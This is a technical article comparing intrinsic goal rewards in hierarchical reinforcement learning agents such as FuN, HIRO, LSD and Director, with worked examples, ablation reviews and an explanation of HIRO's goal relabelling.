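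A straight-line distance ignores obstacles. An ant on the wrong side of a thin wall may be half a unit from its target but need a hundred steps to reach it. The reward then favours pressing against the wall over walking around it, because the detour first takes the ant farther away. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) addresses this by measuring the distance in a learned subgoal space, where a target that is physically close but hard to reach should be far away. The reward formula stays the same, so the encoder has to account for obstacles.

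### The inner product of movement and direction

If the cosine ignores distance and the negative distance insists on an exact endpoint, the inner product falls between the two. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used it to train a worker without a manager or a task. Their algorithm, LSD, draws a random vector $g$ at the start of each episode and rewards the worker at every step with

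$$r_t = (z_{t+1} - z_t) \cdot g$$

For a goal of length 1, this is the cosine multiplied by the length of the movement. The movement (3, 1) has a length of 3.16 and a cosine of 0.95, which gives 3.

Park and colleagues arrived at the formula by expanding a squared distance. Writing $\Delta z$ for the whole movement,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \Delta z \rVert^2 = g \cdot \Delta z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2$$

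The term $g \cdot \Delta z$ rewards movement in the goal's direction. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2$ penalises long movements in any direction, and the last term depends only on the goal. For $g = (3, 0)$, moving by (3, 0) gives 9 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, the best possible score. Moving by (6, 0) doubles the first term to 18 but quadruples the penalty to 18, so the total falls to −4.5. LSD drops the penalty, so the worker always earns more reward by moving farther in the goal's direction.

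Without the penalty, the reward has no endpoint and does not account for sideways drift. In the table, (3, 1) and (3, 4) both score 3, although the second movement goes more sideways than forward. A wall can make this worse, because an ant that slides diagonally along it keeps earning reward for its forward movement, however far off course it ends up.

In return, the inner product is hard to exploit by going round in circles. While the goal stays the same, the rewards for individual steps add up to the inner product of the goal with the total movement:

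$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (z_{t+1} - z_t) \cdot g = (z_T - z_0) \cdot g$$

The intermediate positions cancel when the rewards are summed. The agent that moves forward for nine steps and then jumps back gets 9 − 9 = 0, and every other loop also sums to zero. Discounting gives this agent a small positive return, because the forward steps come first and count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one round of the loop returns 0.43, compared with 8.65 for the nine forward steps alone.

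### The cosine of a state is not the cosine of a movement

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* introduced Director, which also uses something like a cosine, but between different vectors. FuN's cosine compares a movement with a direction. Director's manager sets a target state, and the reward compares the worker's current latent state with that target, treating both as vectors from the origin of the latent space.

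The two cosines can differ completely. Suppose Director's target is (10, 0), FuN's goal is (1, 0), and the ant moves from (10, 5) to (10, 4). The movement is at right angles to FuN's goal, so their cosine is 0, but the cosine of the ant's new state with Director's target is 0.93. If the ant instead moves from (−5, 0) to (−4, 0), the movement has a cosine of 1 with FuN's goal, but the new state has a cosine of −1 with Director's target. Standing still earns nothing new under FuN's reward, while a Director worker can stay at its target and receive the full reward at every step.

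Ordinary cosine similarity normalises the state, so it scores only the state's direction from the origin and ignores its distance. If the goal is (10, 0), the state (0.1, 0) scores 1, while (10, 2) scores only 0.98 despite being far closer to the goal. If the manager then changes the goal to (0, 10), a worker at (0.1, 0) can score 1 again by moving 0.14 to (0, 0.1), whereas a worker at (10, 0) would have to travel 14.1 to reach the new goal. According to *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, normalising the state in this way encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where a small movement satisfies any goal.

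Director's solution is to divide both vectors by the length of the longer one, which gives the max-cosine reward:

$$r_t = \frac{g}{m} \cdot \frac{z_{t+1}}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g \rVert,\ \lVert z_{t+1} \rVert\big)$$

This equals the ordinary cosine multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one. The worker scores 1 only if the state matches the target in both direction and length. The state (0.1, 0) now scores 1 × 0.1/10 = 0.01, and (10, 2) scores 0.96. Going too far also lowers the score, so (20, 0) scores 0.5.

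The worker's value function estimates the rewards that would follow if the same goal continued beyond its eight steps, so training still favors moving toward targets the worker cannot reach in that time. *Hieros* (2023), a later agent with a separate world model for each of its several levels, uses the same max-cosine reward.

Both cosines of states measure angles from the origin, so they also depend on where the origin is. Suppose every latent state has a third coordinate of about 100. The target (10, 0, 100) and the state (−10, 0, 100) are opposite in the coordinates that vary, yet their max-cosine is 0.98. The distance between them is 20 with or without the third coordinate. Rewards based on movements don't have this problem either, since a constant coordinate cancels when we subtract one state from another.

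### Director's four goal rewards on eight tasks

The supplement to *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* compares the max-cosine reward with three alternatives. The table shows each formula and the reward it gives when the target is (10, 0).

| Name in the supplement | Formula | State (0.1, 0) | State (10, 2) | State (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosineMax | $g \cdot z / m^2$ | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
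| Inner | $g \cdot z$ | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| InnerNormed | $g \cdot z / \lVert g \rVert^2$ | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| L2Norm | $-\lVert g - z \rVert$ | −9.9 | −2 | −10 |

The comparison covers eight tasks that differ a good deal in what they demand:

- Breakout is an Atari game in which the agent bounces a ball to destroy bricks.
- In Crafter, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and survives in a two-dimensional world.
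- Reacher Easy asks a simple arm to touch a target.
- Walker Walk and Humanoid Walk are walking tasks for simulated bodies with two legs.
- Acrobot Swingup involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright.
- In DMLab Goals Small, the agent searches a three-dimensional maze for an object, which then teleports it to a random place.
- Ant Maze L is one of Director's four ant mazes, where the agent has a first-person camera and gets a reward only while it is at the goal.

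The supplement gives the results as learning curves, without listing scores for each task. On all the tasks, the three rewards based on inner products performed well and the distance reward did substantially worse. The supplement's hypothesis is that inner products do better because they let a goal leave some coordinates unspecified by setting them to zero.

For example, the first latent coordinate might encode the ant's position and the second the pose of its legs. With the target (10, 0), the states (8, 0) and (8, 6) have the same inner product of 80. They also have the same max-cosine, 0.8, because neither is longer than the target. Their distances from the target are 2 and 6.3. Under the distance reward, the worker gets the maximum reward only if it also holds its legs in the pose encoded as zero.

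Large reward values don't explain the distance reward's poor results, because Inner can also take large values and did well. The penalty for overshooting doesn't explain them either, because the max-cosine also penalises overshooting. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but the supplement has no experiment that tests it directly, such as one that masks some coordinates out of the distance.

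InnerNormed and Inner both reward the worker for overshooting its target, apparently without much harm. Perhaps the worker can't easily lengthen its latent state, because a world model trained to reconstruct images determines that length. The loophole at the origin is supported by an argument, not by the comparison, which omits the ordinary cosine and so doesn't show how much damage the loophole would do.

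This need not conflict with HIRO, where the distance reward did much better than a cosine. HIRO's cosine was between a movement and a displacement, and its distances were between physical positions. Director's distances are between learned vectors of 1,024 numbers, most of which may have little to do with the manager's purpose. HIRO with the distance reward also solved none of the three navigation tasks once Nachum and colleagues moved its goals into a learned space. That fits the idea that distance rewards work worse in learned spaces, but doesn't establish it, because a learned space can fail for other reasons.

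### Latent scale

The scale of an encoder's latent space is arbitrary. If training doubles every latent coordinate, the ant behaves as before, but all distances double. A worker rewarded by negative distance that was one unit short of its target now receives −2 instead of −1. LSD's inner product also doubles if the goal keeps its length. FuN's cosine and Director's max-cosine stay the same, and *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* lists this as one advantage of Director's reward.

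If the intrinsic reward is the worker's only reward, scaling it uniformly doesn't change which behaviour is best, but the worker's value estimates will be wrong until it relearns them. If the worker also receives the task reward, scaling the intrinsic reward changes the relative influence of the two. For example, if reaching the target earns a task reward of 1 and the typical intrinsic reward changes from −1 to −10, the task reward will have far less influence on the worker's behaviour, even though the weights on the two rewards are the same.

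Coordinates can also differ in scale, which changes the best behaviour. HIRO's manager can set goals that change the ant's horizontal position by up to 10 but the orientation of its torso by only up to 1. If the ant is off by 10 in position and by 1 in orientation, the distance is 10.05. Correcting the orientation would reduce that distance by only 0.05, so the reward depends almost entirely on position until the ant gets close. This suits a maze, but the weighting depends on the units of the robot's readings. In a learned space, it depends on how the encoder was trained. Cosines and inner products have the same weakness, because coordinates with large values dominate them.

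### What if the encoder also learned from the reward?

So far, the worker could earn more only by changing what the agent does. If training also adjusted the encoder to raise the intrinsic reward, the encoder could do the job alone, and each formula has its own shortcut:

- For the distance to a target state, the encoder could map every state to the same point. The worker would then always be at its target.
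- For the inner product, it could multiply its outputs by 100, and every step along the goal would earn 100 times as much.
- The cosine does not respond to scale, but the encoder could output something that always changes in the same way. Nachum and colleagues' ant observes the current time step as part of its state. An encoder that computed $z = (t, 0)$ would give a cosine of 1 with the goal (1, 0) at every step, even if the ant lay on its back.

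FuN avoids this because the worker's update treats the intrinsic reward as a fixed number. The update changes the probabilities of actions and passes no gradient through the cosine to the encoder. It still shifts the latent space, because it trains the perceptual layers that the worker shares with the manager, but this shift isn't optimized to raise the reward. In Director, the world model learns the latent states from its own objective, and it couldn't reconstruct images if it mapped everything to one point.

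This problem has occurred in skill discovery. DIAYN, which preceded LSD, gives the worker a random vector $g$, and its continuous form trains the encoder and the worker together to bring $\phi(x_{t+1})$ close to $g$. Because $g$ varies, the encoder cannot map every state to one point, but it can map states that barely differ to points far apart. Park and colleagues found that the ant trained with DIAYN learned to hold different poses in place. The encoder could map joint angles to the required vectors, so the worker could earn its reward without making the ant walk.

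LSD also trains its encoder on the worker's objective, but with a constraint:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all states } x, y$$

Two latent states can be no farther apart than the original states. The encoder therefore cannot inflate its outputs indefinitely, and beyond a certain point the worker can earn more reward only by changing the state more. With this constraint, the ant learned to travel far in many directions. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept the inner product but bounded the encoder by the number of steps between states instead.

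Less extreme trouble can arise when a cosine trains the latent state directly. Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, added directional goals to a network that solves grid puzzles by repeatedly updating a slow and a fast hidden state. The slow part issues a direction every few updates, and training adds a penalty of

$$\lambda \big(1 - \cos(z_{t+P} - z_t,\ g_t)\big)$$

where $z$ is the fast hidden state, $P$ is the number of updates the direction lasts, and $\lambda$ is a weight. There is no environment here, and the "worker" acts by changing its own latent state, so the gradient of the cosine reaches that state directly.

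With $P = 4$, the best weight was 0.05. At 0.10 the puzzle loss was 1.636, about the same as the 1.640 without goals, and at 0.20 or above it was worse. In a separate test at 0.10, with one run per version, the loss was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.230 with random directions and 1.227 with none. Chadha concludes that a weight that is too large pulls the hidden state towards directions that satisfy the cosine but do not help solve the puzzle.

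The evidence is weak because all these losses were measured on the training puzzles, and even the best weight helped only slightly. With $P = 3$, five runs averaged a loss of 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045. That average is about one standard deviation better than the version without goals, and at least one of the five runs was worse than that version. With $P = 1$, the loss was 1.674, also worse than having no goals. A cosine over a single update might be a poor training signal, but $P$ also sets how long each goal lasts, and the two effects can't be separated in this experiment.

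### The rewards compared

The rows for movements apply to directional or displacement goals, and the rows for states apply to target-state goals.

| Reward | What it pays for | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of movement and direction, averaged over $c$ steps (FuN) | Moving at a small angle to the goal | How far the agent moves; loops much longer than $c$ |
| Negative distance to a displaced target (HIRO) | Being close to one endpoint, as early as possible | Obstacles on the way; which coordinates the manager cares about |
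| Inner product of movement and direction (LSD) | Total progress along the goal | Sideways drift; any intended stopping point; inflation of the latent space, unless a constraint limits it |
| Ordinary cosine of state and target state | Lying in the same direction from the origin as the target | Distance from the origin, so a state close to it can satisfy any goal |
| Inner product of state and target state (Inner, InnerNormed) | Lying far out in the target's direction | Overshooting; coordinates that the target sets to zero |
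| Max-cosine of state and target state (Director) | Matching the target's direction and length | Differences that are small beside a large constant coordinate; coordinates that the target sets to zero, while the state is no longer than the target |

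## Do directional goals work better than target states?

The direct evidence is limited. In 2017, Vezhnevets and colleagues replaced FuN's directional goals with absolute ones and got clearly lower scores, but they published the result only as learning curves. Most of the other relevant experiments compare whole agents that differ in many ways.

Vezhnevets and colleagues gave two reasons to expect directions to work better than target states. A worker can usually shift the latent state in a given direction, but it may be unable to reach an arbitrary point. Directions are also easier to reuse. In a submarine game, "swim up for air" is useful almost anywhere in the sea. Similarly, "east" makes sense in every corridor of the ant's maze, but from most places the ant can't reach a target at the far end within ten steps.

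Both reasons apply equally to a displacement goal of modest length. A full test would therefore need three versions of one agent with the same encoder and training algorithm, one using directions as goals, one using displacements and one using target states. None of the experiments below includes all three versions.

### FuN against an agent without a manager

FuN's best-known results come from a comparison with a flat agent that has the same convolutional layers, followed by an ordinary LSTM with 316 units, and about as many weights as FuN. Both agents learn with A3C, an algorithm that uses only fresh experience.

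For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 100 agents with different hyper-parameters, the settings fixed before training. For each agent, they randomly drew a learning rate, an entropy penalty, which affects how varied the agent's actions are, and, for FuN, the weight on the intrinsic reward. The learning curves show the average of the five agents with the highest final scores.

Both methods get the same number of attempts, but the curves show each method's best performance, not its typical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five out of 100 average about two standard deviations above the mean. If two methods both averaged 100 points, with standard deviations of 10 and 50, their curves would end at about 120 and 200.

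FuN clearly beat the LSTM agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*. To reach 400 points, the player has to take a key and open a door in the first room. FuN did this in under 200 epochs of a million observations each, then visited several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 epochs to reach 400 points and stayed there until about epoch 900. Vezhnevets and colleagues had to widen the LSTM's hyper-parameter search to see any progress.

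However, the two agents also differed in how far ahead they looked. FuN's manager had a discount factor of 0.999, compared with 0.99 for the LSTM agent. Training also traced errors back through 400 steps for FuN, but normally only 40 for the LSTM agent.

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested whether these settings could explain the gap on a wider set of Atari games. They tried discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 for the LSTM agent and FuN's manager, and kept FuN's worker at 0.95. They also tried tracing errors back through 100 steps for the LSTM agent, which made it significantly worse.

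| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN far ahead, with a manager discount of 0.99 |
| Frostbite | FuN ahead by a factor of 7, with a manager discount of 0.95 |
| Enduro | Every LSTM agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | All agents about equal |
| Seaquest, Breakout | LSTM agent best, with a discount of 0.95 |
| Alien | LSTM agent ahead |

The pattern roughly fits the idea that a manager helps when rewards come late. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to accelerate and steer for some time before earning points for overtaking another car. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that Seaquest and Breakout need little long-term credit assignment, so an agent that favors immediate rewards does better in those games.

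FuN was also tested on four games that Bacon and colleagues had used for Option-Critic. It scored about the same as Option-Critic on Seaquest, twice as high on Ms. Pac-Man, more than three times as high on Zaxxon and more than 20 times as high on Asterix. The Option-Critic scores came from its original paper, where Option-Critic did about as well as DQN, an older algorithm that is much weaker than A3C. Some of the gap may therefore come from the underlying algorithm.

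The last set of tasks tested memory in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional first-person environment:

- In the water maze, the agent searches a pool for a hidden platform, which stays in the same place for the whole episode. Each time the agent finds it, the agent restarts from a random position.
- In the T-maze, one of two objects gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and the agent has to remember which is which. A harder version also varies the length of the corridors.
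- In the non-match task, the agent sees an object in one room and then has to pick the different object in the next room.

FuN learned faster than the LSTM agent and reached a higher final reward on all the tasks. In the water maze, FuN first searched in different places. On later attempts, it circled the pool at the platform's distance from the edge and always found the platform. The LSTM agent circled at roughly the same radius every time and didn't appear to use its memory.

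The longer memory provided by FuN's dilated LSTM is not enough by itself to explain these results. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a flat agent with a dilated LSTM, and it generally did worse than both FuN and the ordinary LSTM agent. But a flat agent has no goals, so none of these comparisons shows whether directional goals work better than target states.

### Replacing FuN's parts

To test how much the type of goal matters, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran an ablation in which they made FuN's goals absolute instead of directional, adjusted the worker's intrinsic reward to match, and left everything else the same. The agent still learned to some degree but performed significantly worse.

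This is the most direct comparison of directions and target states in the FuN experiments, but the result depends on details the paper leaves out. The paper gives no formula for the adjusted reward, although the choice between a cosine and a distance can matter as much as the choice of goal. It also doesn't say whether the absolute goals still had length 1. If they did, each goal could specify only a line outwards from the origin, not a point on it.

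FuN's latent space may also suit absolute goals badly, because its states have no negative entries but its goals can. If the manager outputs a random goal with about half its entries negative, no latent state can match those entries, and the cosine between a state and the goal is at most about 0.71. Directional goals avoid this problem because a change in state can have negative entries. Training might teach the manager to avoid impossible targets, but it would have to learn this in addition to the task. The ablation is therefore decent evidence that directions suit FuN, but weaker evidence that they would suit an agent built around targets.

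Two other ablations change how the manager learns. In one, the manager learns by the conventional policy gradient, with goals drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the other, called "non-Feudal", the manager learns from the worker's gradients and the worker gets no intrinsic reward. Both did significantly worse than FuN. The Gaussian version is fairly good evidence for FuN's update, because it keeps the rest of the design. The non-Feudal version changes two things at once, so we can't tell whether the gradients or the missing reward made it worse.

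Shortening the manager's horizon from ten steps to one also hurt performance, but less than the other ablations did. This is surprising, because the manager is supposed to look further ahead than the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that even a manager with a one-step horizon learns useful properties of the task and passes them on to the worker. Replacing the manager's dilated LSTM with an ordinary one made the system fail completely, most likely because training failed when gradients had to pass back through hundreds of consecutive updates.

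Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested whether FuN's skills carry over when the agent acts at a different speed. They took an agent that repeated each action for four frames and continued training it without the repeats, so that it made four times as many decisions. To compensate, they multiplied the manager's horizon and the dilation of its LSTM by four and adjusted the discount factors. A discount of 0.99 per four frames, for example, corresponds to about 0.9975 per frame.

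The transferred FuN agent did significantly better than a transferred LSTM agent and than FuN and LSTM agents trained from scratch. Earlier training helped the FuN agent on every game but helped the LSTM agent only on Ms. Pac-Man. This supports the idea that the manager's knowledge does not depend on the worker's exact actions. It doesn't favour directions over other kinds of goal, though, because with a horizon four times as long, each goal still covers the same stretch of game time, so a displacement or a target state should keep its meaning too. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not transfer an agent with absolute goals.

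### FuN's parts inside HIRO

In 2018, Nachum and colleagues tested three ideas from FuN in HIRO, first one at a time and then together. One was the cosine reward that did so badly. They used four tasks with a simulated ant. In Ant Gather, the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to go around a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would jam the block in its path. In Ant Fall, it pushes a block into a chasm and walks across.

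As in the earlier comparison, the Ant Gather score is apples collected minus bombs, the other columns are success rates, and each score is an average over ten runs of 10 million steps.

| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with a learned representation | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
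| HIRO with FuN-style manager training | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| HIRO with a cosine reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| HIRO with all three changes | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The paper labels the ± values as standard errors, but some are too large for that. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so its standard error over ten runs cannot exceed about 0.17. The values are probably standard deviations. If so, the cosine reward may have occasionally worked well. For example, one run at 0.7 and nine at zero would give its Ant Fall result of 0.07 ± 0.22.

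The table appears to be strong evidence against FuN. Two non-feudal methods, SNN4HRL and VIME, also failed on the last three tasks, but they scored 1.92 and 1.42 on Ant Gather, better than any version with FuN's components. How much these results count against directional goals depends on how Nachum and colleagues built each version.

In the learned-representation version, Nachum and colleagues passed the ant's readings through a small neural network with two hidden layers, and expressed the goals and the worker's reward in its output. The goals were still displacements and the reward was still a distance. This version therefore tests a learned goal space, and its zeros aren't evidence for or against directional goals. The network also had to learn from scratch, while HIRO's ordinary goals use position readings that suit navigation from the first step. Nachum and colleagues attribute HIRO's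 advantage to the worker getting a useful reward from the start of training.

HIRO normally replaces each stored goal with one that fits the current worker's behaviour. For FuN-style manager training, Nachum and colleagues instead replaced it with a random goal close to the movement that followed. For the ant's horizontal position, the standard deviation was 1 unit, compared with goals of up to 10 units. Like FuN's update, this assumes that the worker roughly follows the manager's goals. But the manager still learns from value estimates that depend on a displacement's length as well as its direction, whereas FuN's manager turns a direction towards good movements or away from bad ones.

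The cosine reward row comes closest to comparing a directional goal with a displacement, but only the worker's reward became directional. The manager still chose displacements.

The row with all three changes adds little, because the learned representation alone lowers the scores to almost zero. A more useful version would have combined the cosine reward with a manager that outputs directions, while keeping HIRO's position readings. That would have tested directional goals in a space where HIRO already works.

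The training also differed from FuN's in ways that could make FuN's components perform worse. HIRO reuses old experience, while FuN learns only from recent experience. If the encoder changes, a stored latent movement may no longer mean what it did when the agent made it. HIRO's worker learns only from its intrinsic reward, whereas FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which Vezhnevets and colleagues found helpful.

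Nachum and colleagues left out the dilated LSTM because their tasks have few inputs and the ant can observe everything it needs. It's hard to say how much the omission matters. FuN failed without dilation in its own ablation, but that version still had to train an ordinary recurrent network over hundreds of steps. The versions built on HIRO had no recurrent network to train.

These versions were not meant to be exact copies of FuN, and the tasks were very different from the ones FuN was designed for. The ant received short lists of readings instead of images, and in the three navigation tasks it received a task reward at every step based on its distance from the target. The table shows that FuN's ideas did not help HIRO on these tasks, but not that directions are worse than target states, since no version used target states that stay the same wherever the ant starts.

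### How much of the benefit is exploration?

When a hierarchical agent beats a flat one, the hierarchy may have made it easier to learn from experience, or it may have helped the agent collect better experience. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate these two effects using Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. They fixed the goals as relative horizontal positions, so the agents did not have to learn a goal space.

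HIRO normally uses a ten-step interval both for training the manager and for issuing goals. The researchers first varied the two intervals separately, with five runs per setting. Any training interval longer than one step was enough, and lengthening it further had no clear benefit. Issuing goals less often tended to help on three of the tasks but made no difference on Ant Maze. Even an agent that issued a new goal at every step often made some progress, while a flat agent made almost none.

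In the next experiment, a flat "shadow" agent trained alongside HIRO, with 70% of its training data coming from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If the manager's goals made learning itself much easier, the shadow agent should have done clearly worse, because it had to learn which torques to apply without those goals. Instead, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze.

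The shadow agent needed multi-step rewards, which means that each update added up several actual rewards before relying on a value estimate. Three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's data made almost no progress, so the data was also essential.

The researchers then looked for ways to collect similar data without a hierarchy. Their first method, Explore & Exploit, trains one flat agent on the task and another to reach random positions. At regular intervals, the method chooses which agent controls the ant, with a 20% chance of picking the second. The other method, Switching Ensemble, trains five flat agents on the task and picks one at random at each interval. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the maze with a block, and Switching Ensemble fell short on Ant Push.

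Keeping one behaviour for several steps was important for these methods too. Suppose an ant moves one unit per step for 600 steps. If it picks a new random direction at every step, it typically ends up about 24 units from the start. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it ends up about 77 units away. The result is the same whether the command is "go east" or "go ten units east", so directions and displacements can give much the same benefit here.

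Nachum, Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks comes from exploration. The shadow agent is strong evidence for this because it keeps the flat design and changes only the data. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration, though, since the two agents did not train on identical data. Exploration also does not explain all of the benefit, because using separate networks for different behaviours helped consistently, both in HIRO and in the methods without a manager.

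Vezhnevets and colleagues did not run a comparable test. Their LSTM agent never trained on FuN's experience, so we don't know whether FuN did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* because its manager learned more from each game or because it reached more rooms to learn from. Exploration is a less obvious explanation for the results on the memory tasks, where the agent also has to remember what it found. The 2019 experiments used only tasks without hidden information, and the researchers warn that other designs and tasks could give different results.

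They did not test transfer to new tasks either, though Klissarov and colleagues list it, along with credit assignment and exploration, as a possible benefit of hierarchy.

### Recent comparisons

FuN still appears as a baseline, usually against agents with many other advantages. *HERAKLES* (2025) tests it in a version of Crafter with 17 goals, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The manager in HERAKLES is a language model that chooses from skills described in words. When the worker masters a longer task, that task becomes a new skill the manager can choose.

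The other two baselines also use language models. BOSS builds a library of skills, while POAD is a flat agent whose language model chooses each action. All four agents trained for 250,000 steps, with five runs each, and used the same method to choose which goals to practise. The Crafter score combines success rates on all 17 goals and gives extra weight to difficult ones. "Collect four wood" was not a training goal.

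| Measure | HERAKLES | BOSS | POAD | FuN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter score | 39.1 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 7.8 |
| Success rate, collect wood | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Success rate, make a wood pickaxe | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Success rate, collect four wood | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Reported training time | 200 hours on four H100 chips | 100 hours on four H100 chips | 60 hours on four H100 chips | 20 hours on one V100 chip |

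FuN came last by a wide margin, but this is a poor test of directional goals. POAD has no hierarchy and still scored three times as much as FuN, which suggests that the language model was a large advantage in itself. The same language model gave FuN a description of its current task, as a list of numbers, but FuN's manager still had to learn what to do from scratch.

The entire training budget was also only a quarter of the million observations in a single epoch of the 2017 FuN experiments. *HERAKLES* used one weight, 0.5, for FuN's intrinsic reward, while Vezhnevets and colleagues drew 100 random values and reported the best five agents. The result is good evidence that FuN learns slowly compared with agents that start with a language model, but an agent with target states in place of directions might have learned just as slowly.

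Later uses of FuN can also blur the difference between kinds of goals. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs, Informers and Decision Transformers* (2025) uses FuN as a baseline for managing mobile networks and calls its goals directional. But one example, "increase throughput by 10%", is a displacement because it specifies an amount, and another, reducing delay to one millisecond, is a target state. A poor score for this baseline would therefore be weak evidence about how well directional goals work.

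A more relevant experiment appears in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its agent is offline, which means that it learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new experience. When it carries out a task, its subgoals come from a graph of states that are a set travel time apart. The experiment changes only how the worker's training subgoals are chosen and compares three options:

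- random directions
- states a fixed number of steps ahead in the recorded data
- states a fixed travel time ahead

The last option did best on every task. This favours target states, and the comparison is well controlled because the rest of the agent stays the same. But this option also gives the worker the most relevant practice, because the worker later has to reach states at exactly that travel time. The paper explains the result by this match between training and use. The last option also beat the other way of choosing target states, so the kind of goal can't be the only thing that matters. With a manager that issued directions, a worker trained on directions might well have done better.

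Target states can also work poorly because they specify too much. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) compares two agents that discover and learn subgoals in the same way but differ in what counts as reaching one. The first agent reaches a subgoal only when almost every pixel of the screen matches the target image. The second checks only selected features, such as the player's position, so the same subgoal can work in many rooms. The second agent had the best final performance in all three test domains, ahead of the pixel-matching agent and two flat agents.

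This experiment has no directional goals, but it suggests another explanation for FuN's ablation result. Perhaps absolute goals did worse there because they specified the whole latent state, including parts irrelevant to the task. Directions might have a smaller advantage, or none, over targets that leave some coordinates unspecified, as Director's inner-product rewards allow.

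## How can old experience be reused when the worker keeps changing?

FuN learns only from fresh experience. An off-policy algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it, so it usually needs far fewer steps. Nachum and colleagues made HIRO off-policy for this reason, and it learned its ant tasks in a few million steps, equivalent to a few days on a real robot. But the manager's old experience goes out of date as the worker learns.

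### Why the manager's records go stale

Each record in the manager's buffer contains a state $x_t$, the goal $g_t$ that the manager issued, the task rewards over the next $c$ steps and the state $x_{t+c}$ at the end. From these records, the manager learns a function $Q(x, g)$, which estimates the return from issuing goal $g$ in state $x$. Each record moves $Q(x_t, g_t)$ towards the learning target

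$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+c} + \gamma \max_{g'} Q(x_{t+c}, g')$$

Suppose the manager once gave the ant a goal five units east, and the ant fell over after one. Training on that record teaches the manager that this goal moves the ant only one unit, even if the ant can now walk all five. HIRO's buffer holds 200,000 manager records of ten steps each, so in a training run of ten million steps, the oldest record can be two million steps out of date.

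The worker's own records stay valid as it learns, because each one shows which torques in which state led to which next state, and the physics doesn't change. The intrinsic reward is a fixed formula, so the algorithm can also replace the goal in a worker record and recalculate the reward. Nachum and colleagues tried this with random goals. The worker learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, perhaps because it had to learn to satisfy almost any goal, not just the ones the manager used.

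### HIRO's relabelling

HIRO keeps the outcome of an old manager record and changes its goal. It looks for the goal that would make the current worker take the same actions as the old one did. If $\mu(x, g)$ is the action the current worker chooses before adding exploration noise, the new label is

$$\tilde g_t = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(x_i, g_i) \rVert^2, \qquad g_t = g, \quad g_{i+1} = z_i + g_i - z_{i+1}$$

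The exploration noise is Gaussian, so the goal with the smallest squared error also makes the recorded actions most likely. As before, $z$ stands for the ant's raw position readings, and the rule for $g_{i+1}$ keeps the destination fixed. HIRO has to apply that rule separately for each candidate goal, because each has a different destination.

HIRO can't search every possible goal, so it scores ten candidates:

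- the original goal
- the displacement the ant actually achieved, $z_{t+c} - z_t$
- eight random goals from a Gaussian centred on the achieved displacement.

For horizontal position, the standard deviation of the Gaussian is 5 units, half the size of the largest goal. A goal also covers the ant's height, the orientation of its torso and its eight joint angles. Eight random samples are very few for a space with that many dimensions, so the best goal HIRO finds may be much worse than the best one available.

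### An example on a line

Suppose the agent is a point on a line, starting at 0, with a horizon of two steps. The old worker moves half the remaining distance at each step. When told to move by 2, it takes the actions 1 and 0.5 and ends at 1.5. The new worker moves the whole remaining distance in one step.

HIRO compares the recorded actions with what the new worker would do at the recorded positions, 0 and 1.

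| Candidate goal | New worker's action at 0 | New worker's action at 1 | Squared error | Where the new worker would really stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1.5 (achieved) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 (best) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

If one of the random candidates is 1.25, HIRO relabels the record with it. The record then pairs a goal of 1.25 with an endpoint of 1.5, although the new worker would stop at 1.25. This error of 0.25 is smaller than the original record's error of 0.5.

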